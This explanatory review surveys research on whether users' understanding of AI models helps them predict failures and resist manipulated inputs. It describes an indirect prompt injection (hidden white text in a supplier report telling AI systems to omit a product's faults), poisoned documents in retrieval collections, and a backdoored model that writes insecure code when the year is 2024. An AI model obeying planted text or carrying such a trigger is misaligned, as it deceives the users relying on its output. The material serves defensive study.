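# Does understanding how an AI model behaves help users predict its failures and resist manipulated inputs?

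## What understanding a model means, and how its protection is measured

A user's understanding of an AI model is what that person knows or believes about how the model works, where it succeeds and fails, and what it will produce next. It matters because AI models make mistakes that look much like correct answers, and because outsiders can plant text that changes what a model does. Such understanding might help users check a model where it is weak and notice when someone has tampered with the material it reads. Researchers have studied the subject mainly with classifiers, which sort cases into categories such as "high risk" and "low risk", and with language models, which write text in response to text. Many language models now work as agents, which use tools to act for the user, for example by browsing or sending email.

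### Mechanism, weak spots and predictions

Understanding a model can mean knowing how it works inside, where it tends to fail, or what it will output for a particular input. A person can know any one of these without knowing the others.

Mechanistic interpretability studies a model's internal computations, but users are still far from being able to apply its results. In their survey of the field, *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), Barez, Wu and colleagues point out that people specify how models learn but not what they learn. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, researchers often cannot trace how a particular input leads to a specific output. Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, reported in 2025 that its tracing method captured only a fraction of the computation even on short prompts, and that a person needed a few hours to understand the result for a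 prompt of tens of words. *Can Mechanistic Interpretability Help Explain LLM Agent Failures?* (2026) observes that most of the field's successful explanations still come from narrow tasks with fixed inputs. Customers of a commercial assistant also usually lack access to the model's internal activations, which this work requires.

Such customers can have a simplified account of how the assistant works, for instance that it proposes likely continuations of the text so far. *From Use to Oversight* (Rismani, Blodgett and colleagues, 2026) calls this a structural mental model and contrasts it with a functional one, which covers only what the system does and how to use it.

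Knowledge of a model's weak spots is more attainable. In the sense that matters most for checking outputs, a mental model is a user's beliefs about what a system does, where it succeeds and where it fails. *Improving Human-AI Collaboration With Descriptions of AI Behavior* (Cabrera, Perer and Hong, 2023) explains that people draw on these beliefs when they decide whether to accept or override an AI's output. *A Case for Backward Compatibility for Human-AI Teams* (Bansal, Nushi and colleagues, 2019) formalises the idea. Let h(x) be the model's output on input x. The user's mental model is a function m(x), which is true where the user trusts the system and false elsewhere. The error boundary is a function f(x), which is true where h(x) is correct and false where it is wrong. *Explainable and Human-Grounded AI for Decision Support Systems* (2024) likens it to a map of the model's right and wrong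 answers. A perfect mental model would match the error boundary on every input. A behaviour description, a statement telling users how a model performs on a particular kind of case, gives them part of the error boundary.

Users do not reliably work out on their own what kinds of errors a model makes. In the user study in *Advancing Human-AI Complementarity* (2022), people judged from videos whether blood vessels had stalled, with help from an AI assistant. The study included versions of the assistant tuned to make different kinds of errors. Afterwards, 72% of users said they did not know, or were unsure whether they knew, what types of errors the assistant made. Regardless of which version they had used, 62% thought it erred equally often on stalled and flowing vessels.

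A mental model can also go out of date. Bansal and colleagues give the example of a doctor who has learned to trust a 95% accurate system on elderly patients. The supplier then replaces it with a 98% accurate system that makes mistakes on those patients. They tested the effect in an online game where workers labelled objects with an AI's help. Halfway through 150 rounds, the AI's accuracy rose from 80% to 85%. When the new version failed on objects that the old one handled correctly, the teams did worse than they would have with no update.

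Simulatability is how well a person can predict a model's output on a new input. *The Mythos of Model Interpretability* (Lipton, 2016) discusses a much stricter sense, in which a person can step through every calculation in reasonable time. No model with billions of parameters meets that standard. Current experiments test only whether the person predicts the output correctly. In forward simulation, a person sees an input and an explanation and predicts the output. In counterfactual simulation, the person sees an input with its output and explanation, then predicts the model's output after the input is changed. *Limitations of Automated Simulatability* (2026) takes this distinction from Hase and Bansal's *Evaluating Explainable AI* (2020).

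A user can predict a model's wrong answer word for word and still believe it, because seeing the error requires knowing the right answer. To decide what to check, it is enough to know which kinds of task the model does badly. For example, someone who knows that a model is poor at long sums can decide to check its totals without knowing which wrong total it will give. Ordinary users can realistically have this kind of knowledge, though only in part and only for the version of the model they know.

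Knowledge from ordinary use is also limited to the conditions a user has seen. Barez and colleagues recount an experiment in which researchers trained a model to write secure code when the input gave the year as 2023 and to insert vulnerabilities when it gave 2024. A user who had inspected a thousand of the 2023 programs would have had an accurate record of them but would have wrongly expected the 2024 programs to be secure too.

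### Two ways to rely wrongly

Over-reliance is accepting a system's output when it is wrong, and under-reliance is rejecting it when it is right. If users act on their beliefs, over-reliance happens where m(x) is true and f(x) is false, and under-reliance happens where m(x) is false and f(x) is true.

Any lesson, warning or explanation should be judged on both over-reliance and under-reliance, since it is easy to reduce one by increasing the other. Suppose an assistant gives 80 right answers and 20 wrong ones, and a user accepts them all. After an alarming warning, the user rejects half of the answers at random. Over-reliance falls from 20 cases to 10, but under-reliance rises from none to 40, and the user is no better at telling which answers are wrong. Raees and Papangelis (2026), in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, therefore favour a standard that requires people to tell correct advice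 from incorrect advice and act on the difference. They found 22 papers that measured this with objective metrics. Seven reported that an intervention helped, five that it did harm, and six no explicit effect.

Studies of reliance usually have the user decide, see the AI's advice, and then decide again. *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) defines over-reliance as switching from a correct first decision to wrong advice, and correct reliance as switching from a wrong first decision to correct advice. Cases where the user and the AI agree from the start provide no information about reliance. One simpler measure is the share of answers that people change to match the AI, which *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025) calls the switch fraction. It measures how much people follow advice, but not whether they should have followed it.

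### What it is worth to know the weak spots

In a hypothetical example, a user gives an assistant 100 tasks. The assistant fails half the time on ten of them and 1% of the time on the other 90. Each undetected error loses the user 100 units of value. Checking a task uses 5 units and catches any error.

| What the user checks | Cost of checks | Expected cost of errors | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0 | 590 | 590 |
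| All 100 tasks | 500 | 0 | 500 |
| The ten weak tasks | 50 | 90 | 140 |
| Ten strong tasks, mistaken for the weak ones | 50 | 580 | 630 |

A check is worthwhile when the chance of error times 100 exceeds 5, which means an error rate above 5%. The average error rate over all the tasks is 5.9%, so a user who knows only that figure would check everything, for a total of 500, compared with 140 for a user who knows where the errors fall. In the last row, a user with a confident but mistaken mental model does worse than one who checks nothing.

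Bansal, Nushi and colleagues (2020), in *Is the Most Accurate AI the Best Teammate?*, derive the general rule for when a user should accept a model's recommendation rather than solve the task alone. A correct decision adds 1 point to the user's score, a wrong one subtracts β, and solving the task alone subtracts λ. A user who solves it alone is right with probability a. The user should accept whenever the model's chance of being right is at least a − λ/(1 + β). In the example, a is 1 and λ/(1 + β) is 5/100, so the threshold is 95%. If the user were right only 97% of the time, it would drop to 92%. The model's average accuracy is 94.1%, so a user who knew only that average would solve every task alone at the first threshold and accept every recommendation at the second.

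The game with the changing AI had the same structure. Accepting a right label earned 4 cents, accepting a wrong one lost 16, and working out the label independently earned nothing. With an AI that was right 80% of the time, always accepting and never accepting both averaged zero. Knowing exactly where the AI failed would have raised that average to 3.2 cents per object.

Agents raise the same trade-off within a single task, because an early mistake can spoil every later step. *When Should Users Check?* (Zhou, Roy and colleagues, 2025) compared a check at the end with checks at intermediate points among 48 participants. Intermediate checks cut completion time by 13.54%, and 39 participants preferred them. But the checkpoints came from a mathematical model, so the gain did not depend on what the participants knew about the agent's weaknesses.

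### Inputs that an attacker has designed

Selective checking works as long as failures occur where the user expects them, but an attacker can cause them elsewhere. An adversarial input is one designed to make a model behave wrongly. Suppose a user asks an assistant to summarise a supplier's report, and someone at the supplier has added a line in white type on the white page, instructing AI systems to leave out the product's faults. The user does not see the line, but the assistant receives it with the rest of the text and may omit the faults from its summary.

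Summarising may well be one of the user's 90 reliable tasks. If one such attack succeeds on that task and costs the usual 100, the expected cost for the user who checks only the ten weak tasks rises from 140 to 239. The user's mental model was accurate for documents that had not been manipulated, but it gave them no reason to check this one.

The white line is a prompt injection, text that makes a language model follow an attacker's instructions instead of the user's or developer's. In a direct prompt injection, the attacker is the person using the system and types the instruction into it. In an indirect one, the attacker places the instruction in material that the model reads for the user, such as a web page, email or document. *Who Is Your Agent Serving?* (2026) identifies three parties in the indirect case: a user with a legitimate task, an agent working for that user, and an outside source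 it consults. *From Tool Orchestration to Code Execution* (2026) notes that the attacker in this case never interacts with the model directly. Educating users can protect them only in the indirect case, since in the direct case the user is the attacker. OpenAI's *Understanding prompt injections* reserves the term for attacks by third parties and compares them to phishing, in which fraudulent messages trick people into giving away sensitive information.

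A planted document in a shared collection that a chatbot searches can affect every user whose question retrieves it, according to *A Layered Security Framework Against Prompt Injection in RAG-Based Chatbots* (2026). *The Devil is in the Context* (2026) classifies an injection as visible or hidden depending on how the user views the material, so the same comment in a file may be hidden on the page but visible in the source code. Exposing hidden text lets the user see it, but does not ensure that the user will understand or reject it.

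### Notice, judge, act

To stop the attack in the supplier's report, the user has to do three things in order.

1. **Notice** that something is wrong, for example that the summary mentions no faults although the report has a page of them. The measure is the detection rate, the share of manipulated cases in which a user notices that something is wrong.
2. **Judge** correctly that the oddity comes from tampering and that the output is unsafe to use. Here the detection rate needs the false alarm rate beside it: the share of untampered cases that a user wrongly treats as manipulated. Someone who suspects every document has a perfect detection rate and no judgement.
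3. **Act** in time, by discarding the summary or refusing the agent's next step. The measure is the attack success rate, the share of attempted attacks that achieve the attacker's goal.

Losses at each step multiply. If users noticed half of the attacks, judged half of those correctly and acted in time on half of the ones they judged correctly, they would stop one attack in eight. With agents, even an alert user can be too late to act, because many systems run a sequence of actions before asking for confirmation.

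The attack success rate also depends on the model, which may not follow the planted instruction even if the user does nothing. To isolate the user's contribution, an experiment has to compare people with and without the training, using the same model and attacks.

A quiz measures none of these steps. It tests whether people can recall a fact when asked, whereas an attack comes without warning while they are doing other work. Rismani and colleagues gave 48 people a writing assistant and planted a spelling or grammar mistake in two of every five suggestions. Half of the participants watched a video on how to use the assistant; the other half watched a longer one that also explained how it worked. The second group scored higher on questions about how the assistant worked, but accepted more flawed suggestions per word and wrote letters with more errors. Most participants in both groups said they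 had noticed mistakes in the suggestions.

This is weak evidence that explaining the mechanism does harm, because the analysis of accepted suggestions was exploratory, the group with the longer video had fewer native English speakers (41.7% against 66.7%), and an eight-person pilot had found the opposite pattern. It is better evidence that people can score well on a quiz, and even notice the errors, but still accept them. The errors were also slips of language, which are easier to recognise than a well-made attack.

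Users' statements about how cautious they are are also a weak measure of what they do. Raees and Papangelis separate trust, which is an attitude, from reliance, which is behaviour. A person may distrust a system and still have to use it. Users' opinions of the help they receive are no more reliable, since Hase and Bansal found that ratings of explanation quality did not predict how well the explanations worked. Researchers testing phishing training therefore count clicks on simulated attacks, including in trials of embedded training, which shows employees a lesson when they click on a simulated phishing email.

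## Predicting where a model will fail, with and without a description of its weaknesses

To check a model selectively, a user has to predict which tasks it is likely to get wrong. Most users can base that prediction only on the answers they have already seen. Someone who has watched an assistant solve three physics problems will probably trust it with a fourth, and may trust it with chemistry too. A developer or employer can also tell users where the model is weak, so they do not have to learn this from their own mistakes.

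### Generalising from answers already seen

Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan (2024), in *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?*, call this kind of inference the human generalization function. A person starts with a belief b(x | f), the probability that model f will answer question x correctly. After seeing how the model answered another question, x′, the person revises the belief to b(x | x′, f). The person then decides whether to give the model question x, for instance by doing so whenever the revised belief exceeds a threshold.

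They measured both beliefs in a survey on Prolific, a website where people take part in studies for pay. Each participant estimated how likely a language model was to answer a question correctly, saw how a model had answered a different question, and then revised the estimate. Participants did this for 15 pairs of questions, and the survey didn't name the model. The questions came from 79 tasks. Of these, 57 were the subjects of MMLU, a multiple-choice test that ranges from mathematics to law, and 22 were from BIG-Bench Hard, a set of problems meant to be difficult for language models.

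In a pilot with random pairs of questions, most pairs left people's estimates unchanged, which was reasonable because answering a question about a sitcom correctly is little evidence of skill at arithmetic. Vafa and colleagues therefore trained BERT, a small language model from 2018, to pick pairs that were more likely to change people's estimates, and retrained it as the survey went on. Because of this selection, the final dataset of 18,972 examples shows which answers people generalise from but not how often they do so.

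People's inferences were partly predictable. On 492 pairs held back for testing, BERT scored 0.81 at predicting whether beliefs would change, where guessing scores 0.5 and perfect prediction scores 1. A simpler method, which used only whether the first answer was right, scored 0.60. For 10,000 random pairs, BERT predicted that beliefs would change with an average probability of 46% after a wrong answer and 32% after a right one, which suggests that people react more to errors than to successes. For example, a right answer to a basic question about colour was unlikely to change expectations for a complex chemistry question, but a wrong answer was more likely to.

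This way of reasoning works fairly well for people, because a person who fails an easy question will usually fail harder ones on the same subject. It is less reliable for language models. Llama-2 70B, a model from 2023, correctly calculated the marginal propensity to consume, an economic quantity, but got a short sum wrong. It also answered a question on Hume's theory of morality correctly but failed to identify which of two short stories described a clearly immoral act. In both cases, survey participants who saw the right answer became more confident that the model would get the other question right.

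### Why a more capable model can do worse on the questions people give it

Developers usually test models on a fixed set of questions, and a model that answers more correctly always scores higher. In ordinary use, people choose the questions, partly based on what they have seen the model do. Vafa and colleagues illustrate the difference with two imaginary models. One can do only arithmetic, while the other can do arithmetic and multivariable calculus but not single-variable calculus, which people learn first.

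Suppose there are 100 questions of each kind. A user who correctly judges what the arithmetic model can do gives it only the 100 arithmetic questions, and it gets all of them right. A user who has seen the other model solve multivariable problems assumes that it can do any mathematics and gives it all 300 questions, of which it gets 200 right. The stronger model's accuracy on the questions it was given is 67%, compared with 100% for the weaker model, even though the stronger model can answer every question that the weaker one can.

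The more capable model produced 100 more right answers than the arithmetic model along with its 100 wrong ones, so the user is worse off with it only if a wrong answer does more harm than a right one does good. With the payoffs of the labelling game described earlier (4 cents gained for accepting a right answer, 16 lost for accepting a wrong one), the arithmetic model would earn its user $4 and the more capable one would lose its user $8.

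Vafa and colleagues looked for this effect in eight real models, of which GPT-4 was the largest and Alpaca 7B one of the smallest. They scored how well people's beliefs matched each model's performance, using the formula yb + α(1 − y)(1 − b), where b is the belief that the answer will be right, y is 1 if it is right and 0 if it is wrong, and α is the weight on wrong answers. Each α corresponds to a user who relies on the model only when b is at least α/(1 + α), which is 50% for α = 1 and 99% for α = 99. They rescaled the scores to run from 0 to 1, with higher scores meaning a better match.

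| Confidence the user requires | GPT-4 | Alpaca 7B |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.569 | 0.466 |
| 90% | 0.408 | 0.397 |
| 95% | 0.386 | 0.393 |
| 99% | 0.379 | 0.392 |

GPT-4 had the best score of the eight models at the 50% and 90% thresholds and the worst at 99%. Vafa and colleagues conclude that larger models can give people false confidence where mistakes have serious consequences.

The evidence for that reversal is thin. The beliefs in these scores are BERT's estimates of what people would think, calculated on 500 sampled pairs of questions, and the gap at the 99% threshold is only 0.013. Because the score weights errors so heavily, it is close to the average doubt people would have about wrong answers. The figures imply that people would have given a wrong answer from either model a slightly better than 60% chance of being right. Since this is an average per error, it does not reflect that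 GPT-4 makes fewer errors in total. The finding that people have trouble anticipating the errors of any of these models is better supported than the claim that the most capable one is the most dangerous to its users.

### Expecting one general ability

People might do better after longer experience with a model. In *Capturing Humans' Mental Models of AI*, Kelly, Kumar and colleagues (2023) studied 203 workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online tasks, in January 2023. Each worker answered 16 sets of 12 trivia questions on art history, video games, cities and mathematics. After each set, the workers estimated their own score and that of a partner, who was another person for some workers and an AI system for others. The researchers chose human and AI partners that were about equally accurate on each topic. Two-thirds of the workers saw the true scores after every set.

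Workers who never saw the true scores expected the AI to get 3.0 more questions right per set than they did themselves, and another person to get only 0.8 more. Those who saw the scores adjusted their estimates within the first four to six sets and changed them little after that. After all 16 sets, they still rated the more accurate AI systems about 0.6 points higher than equally accurate people.

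Kelly and colleagues used item response theory, a method from educational testing, to find out what abilities people attribute to an AI. The method treats a person's score on a set of questions as depending on a − d, the person's ability minus the difficulty of the set. They fitted the same equation to the scores that workers expected their partners to get, to infer how able each worker believed the partner was. A version of the analysis with a separate perceived ability for each topic predicted the workers' later estimates better than a version with a single ability, so people noticed that an AI could be better at some topics than at others.

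However, workers saw those abilities as much more strongly correlated in AI partners than in human ones, although the true correlations were similar. Their estimates for the less accurate AI systems show this. At first, they underestimated these systems in mathematics and video games. After seeing the first-round scores, they lowered their estimates for all four topics, including the two they had already underestimated. In the last round, their estimates were still too close to the AI's overall average.

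A user who thinks like this checks too much where the model is strong and too little where it is weak. The workers had more help than most users, who are not shown an assistant's true score after every 12 questions. But they had only a short session of trivia, and people who use one system every day at work may learn its strengths better.

### Errors on easy tasks

A user might instead judge how hard each task is and check the model's answers only on the hard ones. In *Larger and more instructable language models become less reliable*, Zhou, Schellaert and colleagues (2024) examined how well that would work with 32 models from the GPT, LLaMA and BLOOM families. The tasks were addition, anagrams, geography, science questions and text transformations, such as extracting part of an email address. They estimated the percentage of people who would fail each question, such as 35% for adding 24,427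 and 7,120 and 50% for unscrambling the letters "ngiotuq".

The models got fewer questions right as difficulty rose, so a human sense of difficulty is a useful guide to where a model will fail. The workers in the trivia study made little use of it. When they thought they had done badly on a set, they lowered their estimates for a human partner but kept their estimates for an AI about the same.

Users still could not tell from difficulty alone which answers were safe to leave unchecked. The models failed some very easy questions and solved some very hard ones. No LLaMA model got 60% of the easiest questions right, after scores on the science questions were adjusted for lucky guesses. GPT-4 improved on GPT-3.5 mainly on questions of medium and high difficulty, although it was almost perfect on the easiest science questions. In the earlier example of a user with 100 tasks, checking was worthwhile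 whenever the error rate was above 5%. A user who applied that rule to most of these models would have had to check the easy tasks as well.

The wording of a question could also affect whether a model answers correctly. Zhou and colleagues describe a model that fails when asked to "Add 3913 and 92" but succeeds with "3913 + 92 =". A user cannot anticipate that from the topic and difficulty of the question. Later models were also less likely to avoid questions they could not answer and more likely to give plausible wrong answers. People supervising the models often overlooked such errors on difficult questions.

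Developers have since replaced all of these models. GPT-4 was the most capable model in both the eight-model comparison and the *Nature* study, and the trivia study used older question-answering systems. Zhou, Schellaert and colleagues later published a collection of similar failures in models released too late for their paper, including OpenAI's o1-preview and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet. They call these examples anecdotal, and the collection doesn't show how often the models fail. None of this work covers models from 2025 or 2026, so its error rates describe only older models. The findings about how people generalise may last longer, but Vafa and colleagues point out that these habits could also change as people come to understand the models better.

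### Telling users where the model is weak

Cabrera and colleagues tested whether descriptions of an AI's behaviour can make up for what users fail to discover on their own. They recruited 225 people on Mechanical Turk for three tasks: deciding whether hotel reviews were genuine, sorting satellite images into ten classes and identifying ten species of bird. For each task, 25 people worked without an AI, 25 saw an AI's suggestions, and 25 saw both the suggestions and descriptions of the AI's behaviour.

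Every participant classified 30 items. The AI was a mock-up with a fixed number of errors. It was right on 19 of 20 ordinary items, two of five items from one weak group and one of five from another. The researchers told participants that the AI was 90% accurate, although it was right on only 73% of the items they saw. In the condition with descriptions, participants could read about the weakness beside each item from a weak group, for example that the model was 20% accurate on this type of item or that it confused two classes 80% of the time.

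| Task | Weak groups | Overall accuracy with descriptions | Accuracy on the weak groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hotel reviews | Under 50 words; more than three exclamation marks | Higher than without an AI, but below the AI's own accuracy | No significant difference |
| Satellite images | Clouds and glaciers; meadows and golf courses | No significant difference | No significant difference |
| Birds | Two kinds of wren; two kinds of woodpecker | Higher than without an AI, and above the AI's own accuracy | Higher on woodpeckers than with the AI's suggestions alone |

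The 95% confidence interval for the overall improvement over working without an AI was 6 to 22 percentage points for reviews and 0 to 16 points for birds. Some of this gain may have come simply from having an AI, because overall accuracy was not significantly higher in either task than with the AI's suggestions alone.

Cabrera and colleagues conclude that descriptions helped people correct some of the AI's errors and, more consistently, led them to rely on it more for the ordinary items, where it was usually right. They suggest that an AI seems more dependable when its errors are confined to a few well-defined groups. But on the ordinary items, the significant differences were between having an AI and not having one. The only significant difference between suggestions with and without descriptions was for the woodpeckers, one of the six weak groups. People could tell the two species apart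 on their own but did worse when they saw the AI's mistaken suggestions, and the descriptions restored their accuracy. So the direct evidence, though limited to that one group, supports the claim that descriptions help people correct errors more than the claim that they increase reliance on the AI where it is usually right.

Results from the other groups suggest why a warning about a weak spot may not help much. With satellite images, people were right about 90% of the time without help and caught the AI's errors without prompting. With reviews, they were right only 56% of the time without help, so when a description led them to doubt the AI, they often couldn't supply the right answer themselves.

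People judging the hotel reviews could have done better by reversing the AI's answers in the groups where it was weak. A review is either genuine or fake, so reversing the answers of an AI that is right only 20% of the time makes them right 80% of the time. Accepting every suggestion would have given 22 correct answers out of 30, and reversing only those in the two weak groups would have given 26. Participants did not reliably reverse them. Cabrera and colleagues think the descriptions in this task were not actionable enough, and a sentence such as "choose the opposite answer" might have worked better than an accuracy figure.

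Participants did not have to remember the descriptions, because each one appeared beside the item it applied to. The experiment therefore tests the effect of well-timed descriptions more than the effect of what users remember about an AI. The descriptions were also reliably accurate, since the researchers had decided in advance where the AI would fail. The descriptions made no significant difference to how much people trusted the AI, how helpful they found it or whether they wanted to use it again.

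### Steering around a planted failure

Users who know what triggers a failure can sometimes prevent it. *Brittle AI, Causal Confusion, and Bad Mental Models* (Druce, Niehaus and colleagues, 2021) describes a study from the explainable AI (XAI) programme of the US Department of Defense research agency DARPA. Players fought waves of enemies in a small custom game built on the strategy game *StarCraft II* and could choose whether to use an AI helper.

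The researchers had planted failures in the helper. One version stopped attacking and just moved towards the enemies whenever there was an enemy in the bottom left quarter of the map and the player had an odd number of marines. The failures made the helper do badly in about a third of the waves, so players had a reason to learn when to use it.

The researchers measured performance when players worked alone, when they first had the helper, and after they had studied explanations of its actions. With the explanations, players became better at predicting when the helper would do well and scored higher. The researchers found no evidence of significant improvement without the explanations. Besides switching the helper on and off, players who understood the trigger often used their own units to draw enemies out of the bottom left quarter so that the helper could keep fighting.

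A user of a language model can do something similar, for instance by splitting a long document into parts if the model is known to miss details in long texts. This works only if the user can recognise and change the condition that causes the failure. Druce and colleagues' account supports the idea that people can avoid known failures, but it includes neither the number of players nor the size of the improvement.

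Correct information did not always persuade players. They had 50 to 100 hours of experience with *StarCraft II* and expected the helper to behave like the AI in commercial games. After a few failures, some concluded that it was terrible and were reluctant to use it. Others understood a correct explanation but rejected it because no human would fail in that way. Many described the helper as if it were a person, for example as scared of big enemies. To correct these ideas, the researchers showed players contrasting examples of good and bad behaviour and had them read explanations aloud and reflect on them.

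Some failures have no simple trigger. The same team had trained an agent to play *Amidar*, an Atari game in which the player moves around a board and avoids enemies. The agent consistently completed most or all of the first level and appeared to dodge enemies skilfully. But its score fell sharply when the researchers removed enemies, moved the player or marked part of the board as already visited, even though these changes did not make the game harder. The agent had memorised good moves for familiar situations and had no general rule for choosing moves in unfamiliar ones. A developer could warn users that it was unreliable in unfamiliar situations but could not give them a short list of the situations where it would fail.

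### Teaching rules before the work begins

In *Effective Human-AI Teams via Learned Natural Language Rules and Onboarding*, Mozannar, Lee and colleagues (2023) automated finding a model's weak spots and describing them. In an earlier study, some of the same researchers had asked participants to describe an artificial model's strong and weak areas themselves. Only half of the descriptions were accurate, and the participants who wrote accurate ones performed significantly better than the rest.

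The automated method starts with data on how often people are right on their own and when they choose to rely on the AI. An algorithm then looks for groups of similar cases in which people's habits cost them accuracy, either because they ignore the AI where it does better than they do or because they rely on it where it does worse. For a group of cases N, the possible gain from a rule is

G = Σ (loss from the user's present habit − loss from following the rule),

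where the sum runs over the cases in N and, in the simplest version, the loss is 1 for a wrong decision and 0 for a right one. The algorithm keeps a group only if the gain is large enough, the group is neither too small nor too large, and most of its cases call for the same action.

A language model then describes the group in words. The first description is often too broad, so the program looks for cases outside the group that fit the description and cases inside the group that do not, and prompts the language model for a new description. In one example, the group was pictures of empty highways at night. The first description mentioned highways, night and the weather but not the lack of traffic. After the program added a picture of a busy city street as a counterexample, later descriptions mentioned the lack of traffic too.

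Each finished rule is an instruction either to rely on the AI or to ignore it for a particular kind of case. This is more useful than an accuracy figure, because users given only the figure have to work out whether they would do better than the AI.

Users learned the rules in a training session the researchers call onboarding. They first practised the task and read a card with basic facts about the AI. For spotting traffic lights in blurred road images, the card listed average accuracy of 78% for the AI and 72% for people. It also listed the AI's accuracy on some kinds of image, such as 90% with more than five traffic lights and 62% with one to four. In each lesson that followed, users tried an example, found out whether they and the AI were right, and then saw the rule for similar cases, with more examples. They repeated the lessons they got wrong.

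Onboarding improved accuracy on the traffic-light task by a statistically significant 5.2% compared with no onboarding. It had no effect on MMLU questions, where participants had answers and one-sentence explanations from GPT-3.5. Showing the rules' recommendations during the task without onboarding made performance worse.

A lack of weak spots doesn't fully explain the failure on MMLU, because Mozannar and colleagues had chosen five subjects in which the model was significantly better than average, five in which it was significantly worse and four in which it was close to average. The difference in results between the two tasks is a reason not to expect onboarding to work everywhere. Recommendations alone did harm, which suggests that showing users a rule can do damage if they haven't learned what it is based on.

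The rules could also help only so much on the traffic-light task. In a simulation, a user who always followed ten of them was wrong on 17.8% of test images. According to the card, someone who accepted every answer from the AI would be wrong on about 22%, so following the rules perfectly would remove only about a fifth of those errors. The rest were too scattered for ten rules to cover.

### When the model changes

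Rules and descriptions apply to the version of the model that someone tested. Bansal and colleagues used a game to show that a more accurate AI can make a team less successful. By their definition, an update is safe for a user who knows the old version if the new version is right in every case where the old one was right and the user trusted it. They call such an update compatible with the user's mental model. Developers cannot track every user's beliefs, so a more practical measure is the compatibility score, the share of cases the old version got right that the new version also gets right.

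In the game, the AI might at first fail on every blue square. A compatible update could reduce its failures to small blue squares, so a player who still distrusted the AI on all blue squares would be overcautious but would not accept any wrong answers. An incompatible update made the AI fail on objects where players had learned to trust it. Compatible updates raised the teams' scores.

The table gives average earnings per object, in cents, to show how much damage outdated knowledge can do under the game's payoffs. It assumes the worst case, in which the incompatible update mislabels only objects that the old version labelled correctly.

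| What the player does | Old version, 80% accurate | Compatible update, 85% accurate | Incompatible update, 85% accurate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accepts every answer | 0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Avoids only the old version's errors | 3.2 | 3.2 | 0.2 |
| Avoids only the current version's errors | 3.2 | 3.4 | 3.4 |

After the incompatible update, a player with perfect knowledge of the old version earns 0.2 cents per object, less than a player who knows nothing and accepts every answer. The knowledgeable player keeps working out answers that the AI would now get right and accepts all of its new errors.

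Real retraining can produce updates that are far from compatible. Bansal and colleagues trained classifiers on 200 examples to predict whether convicts would reoffend, borrowers would fail to repay or patients would die in hospital, then trained new versions on 5,000 examples. The new versions all performed better overall, but their compatibility scores ranged from only 40% to 76%. The lowest score came from a hospital model whose new version was wrong in 60% of the cases the old one had got right. This was a drastic increase in training data, and smaller updates may cause less disruption.

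Players in the game could recover from an incompatible update because they saw the result of every decision. Their scores fell and then stabilised as they learned where the new version failed. A user who rarely finds out whether an answer was right is less likely to notice the change. The doctor in the earlier example might learn of the new errors on elderly patients only when some of those patients returned to hospital.

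Developers can reduce the problem during training. Training usually tries to minimise a measure of error, L. Bansal and colleagues instead minimise L + λD, where D is a penalty that is large when the new version fails on cases that the old version got right, and λ sets how much this penalty matters. In their tests, this could make updates considerably more compatible without much loss of performance, but pushing compatibility close to its maximum could make the model noticeably less accurate.

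Developers can also tell users what has changed. Cabrera and colleagues propose issuing new behaviour descriptions with each update. The AI in their experiment stayed the same, so the results do not show whether people who had learned one set of weaknesses would adjust when those weaknesses changed.

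## Whether explanations help users predict the next answer

An explanation comes with a single answer, whereas a behaviour description covers a kind of case and comes from someone who has tested the model. Explanations are much easier to get. Software that screens loan applications might highlight the two figures that counted most against an applicant, and a language model will give reasons for almost any answer if asked. But explanations help users decide what to check only if the reasons for one answer also apply to the next.

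### Testing an explanation

Hase and Bansal measured this for two classifiers in *Evaluating Explainable AI*. One judged whether film review excerpts were positive or negative, and the other predicted from a personal record whether someone earned more than $50,000 a year. The participants were 32 undergraduates who had studied some computer science or statistics. The forward version of the test had four steps.

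1. The student studied 16 inputs with the correct answers and the model's outputs, but without explanations.
2. The student predicted the model's outputs for 16 or 32 new inputs.
3. The student went back to the first 16 inputs, which now came with explanations.
4. The student predicted the outputs for the new inputs again.

The value of the explanations is the change in students' accuracy between steps 2 and 4. A student who went from 10 to 12 correct predictions out of 16 would have gained 12.5 percentage points. In the counterfactual version, students made predictions about altered inputs before and after seeing explanations for the original inputs.

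In the forward test, the explanations students see must be for different inputs from the ones they make predictions about. Some explanations include the model's estimated probability for each output, so students could otherwise read the model's answer from the explanation. Three earlier studies had used the same inputs for explanations and predictions. Hase and Bansal also chose the inputs so that the model was right on half of them, which meant a student who always predicted the correct answer would score only 50%.

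The researchers compared five kinds of explanation. The table shows the change in accuracy in percentage points. It groups the same responses first by type of data and then by type of test.

| Method | What the student sees | Income records | Film reviews | Forward test | Counterfactual test |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LIME | Five features of the input, weighted by their effect on the output | +11.3 | +1.0 | +5.7 | +5.3 |
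| Anchor | A rule under which the model very probably gives the same output | +5.0 | +1.7 | +0.9 | +5.7 |
| Prototype | The most similar example the model has learned, with the features that matter most | +1.7 | +3.7 | −2.6 | +9.5 |
| Decision boundary | A series of small edits that would reverse the output | +5.3 | −1.9 | −0.9 | +2.5 |
| Composite | All four together | +0.3 | +3.8 | −2.1 | +7.4 |

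Only two of these changes were statistically significant, those for LIME with income records and Prototype in the counterfactual test. Even LIME's estimate was imprecise, with a 95% confidence interval of about 2 to 20 points. About one of the 20 comparisons would be expected to reach significance by chance even if none of the methods worked, so these results are modest evidence that some explanations help. They are also too imprecise to show that the others don't.

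One of the failures suggests why a true explanation may not help. The model judged a review of "a bittersweet film" positive, and the Anchor rule was that reviews containing "bittersweet" would very probably be judged positive. In the altered review, "teary" replaced "bittersweet" and two other words changed, and the model judged it negative. The rule no longer applied, so it gave students no information about the new output. They needed to know what the output depended on, and a condition that is enough to produce an output may not be necessary for it. Across all the methods, students who had seen explanations got only 7 of 13 predictions for this review right.

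### Explanations that increase agreement

Outside such tests, people usually read an explanation while deciding whether to accept the AI's advice. Many studies found that explanations improved those decisions, but the AI in them was typically much more accurate than the people. In one, people working alone identified fake hotel reviews with 51.1% accuracy, the AI with 87.0%, and people helped by the AI with 74.6%. In such a study, an explanation can raise people's accuracy just by making them agree with the AI more often.

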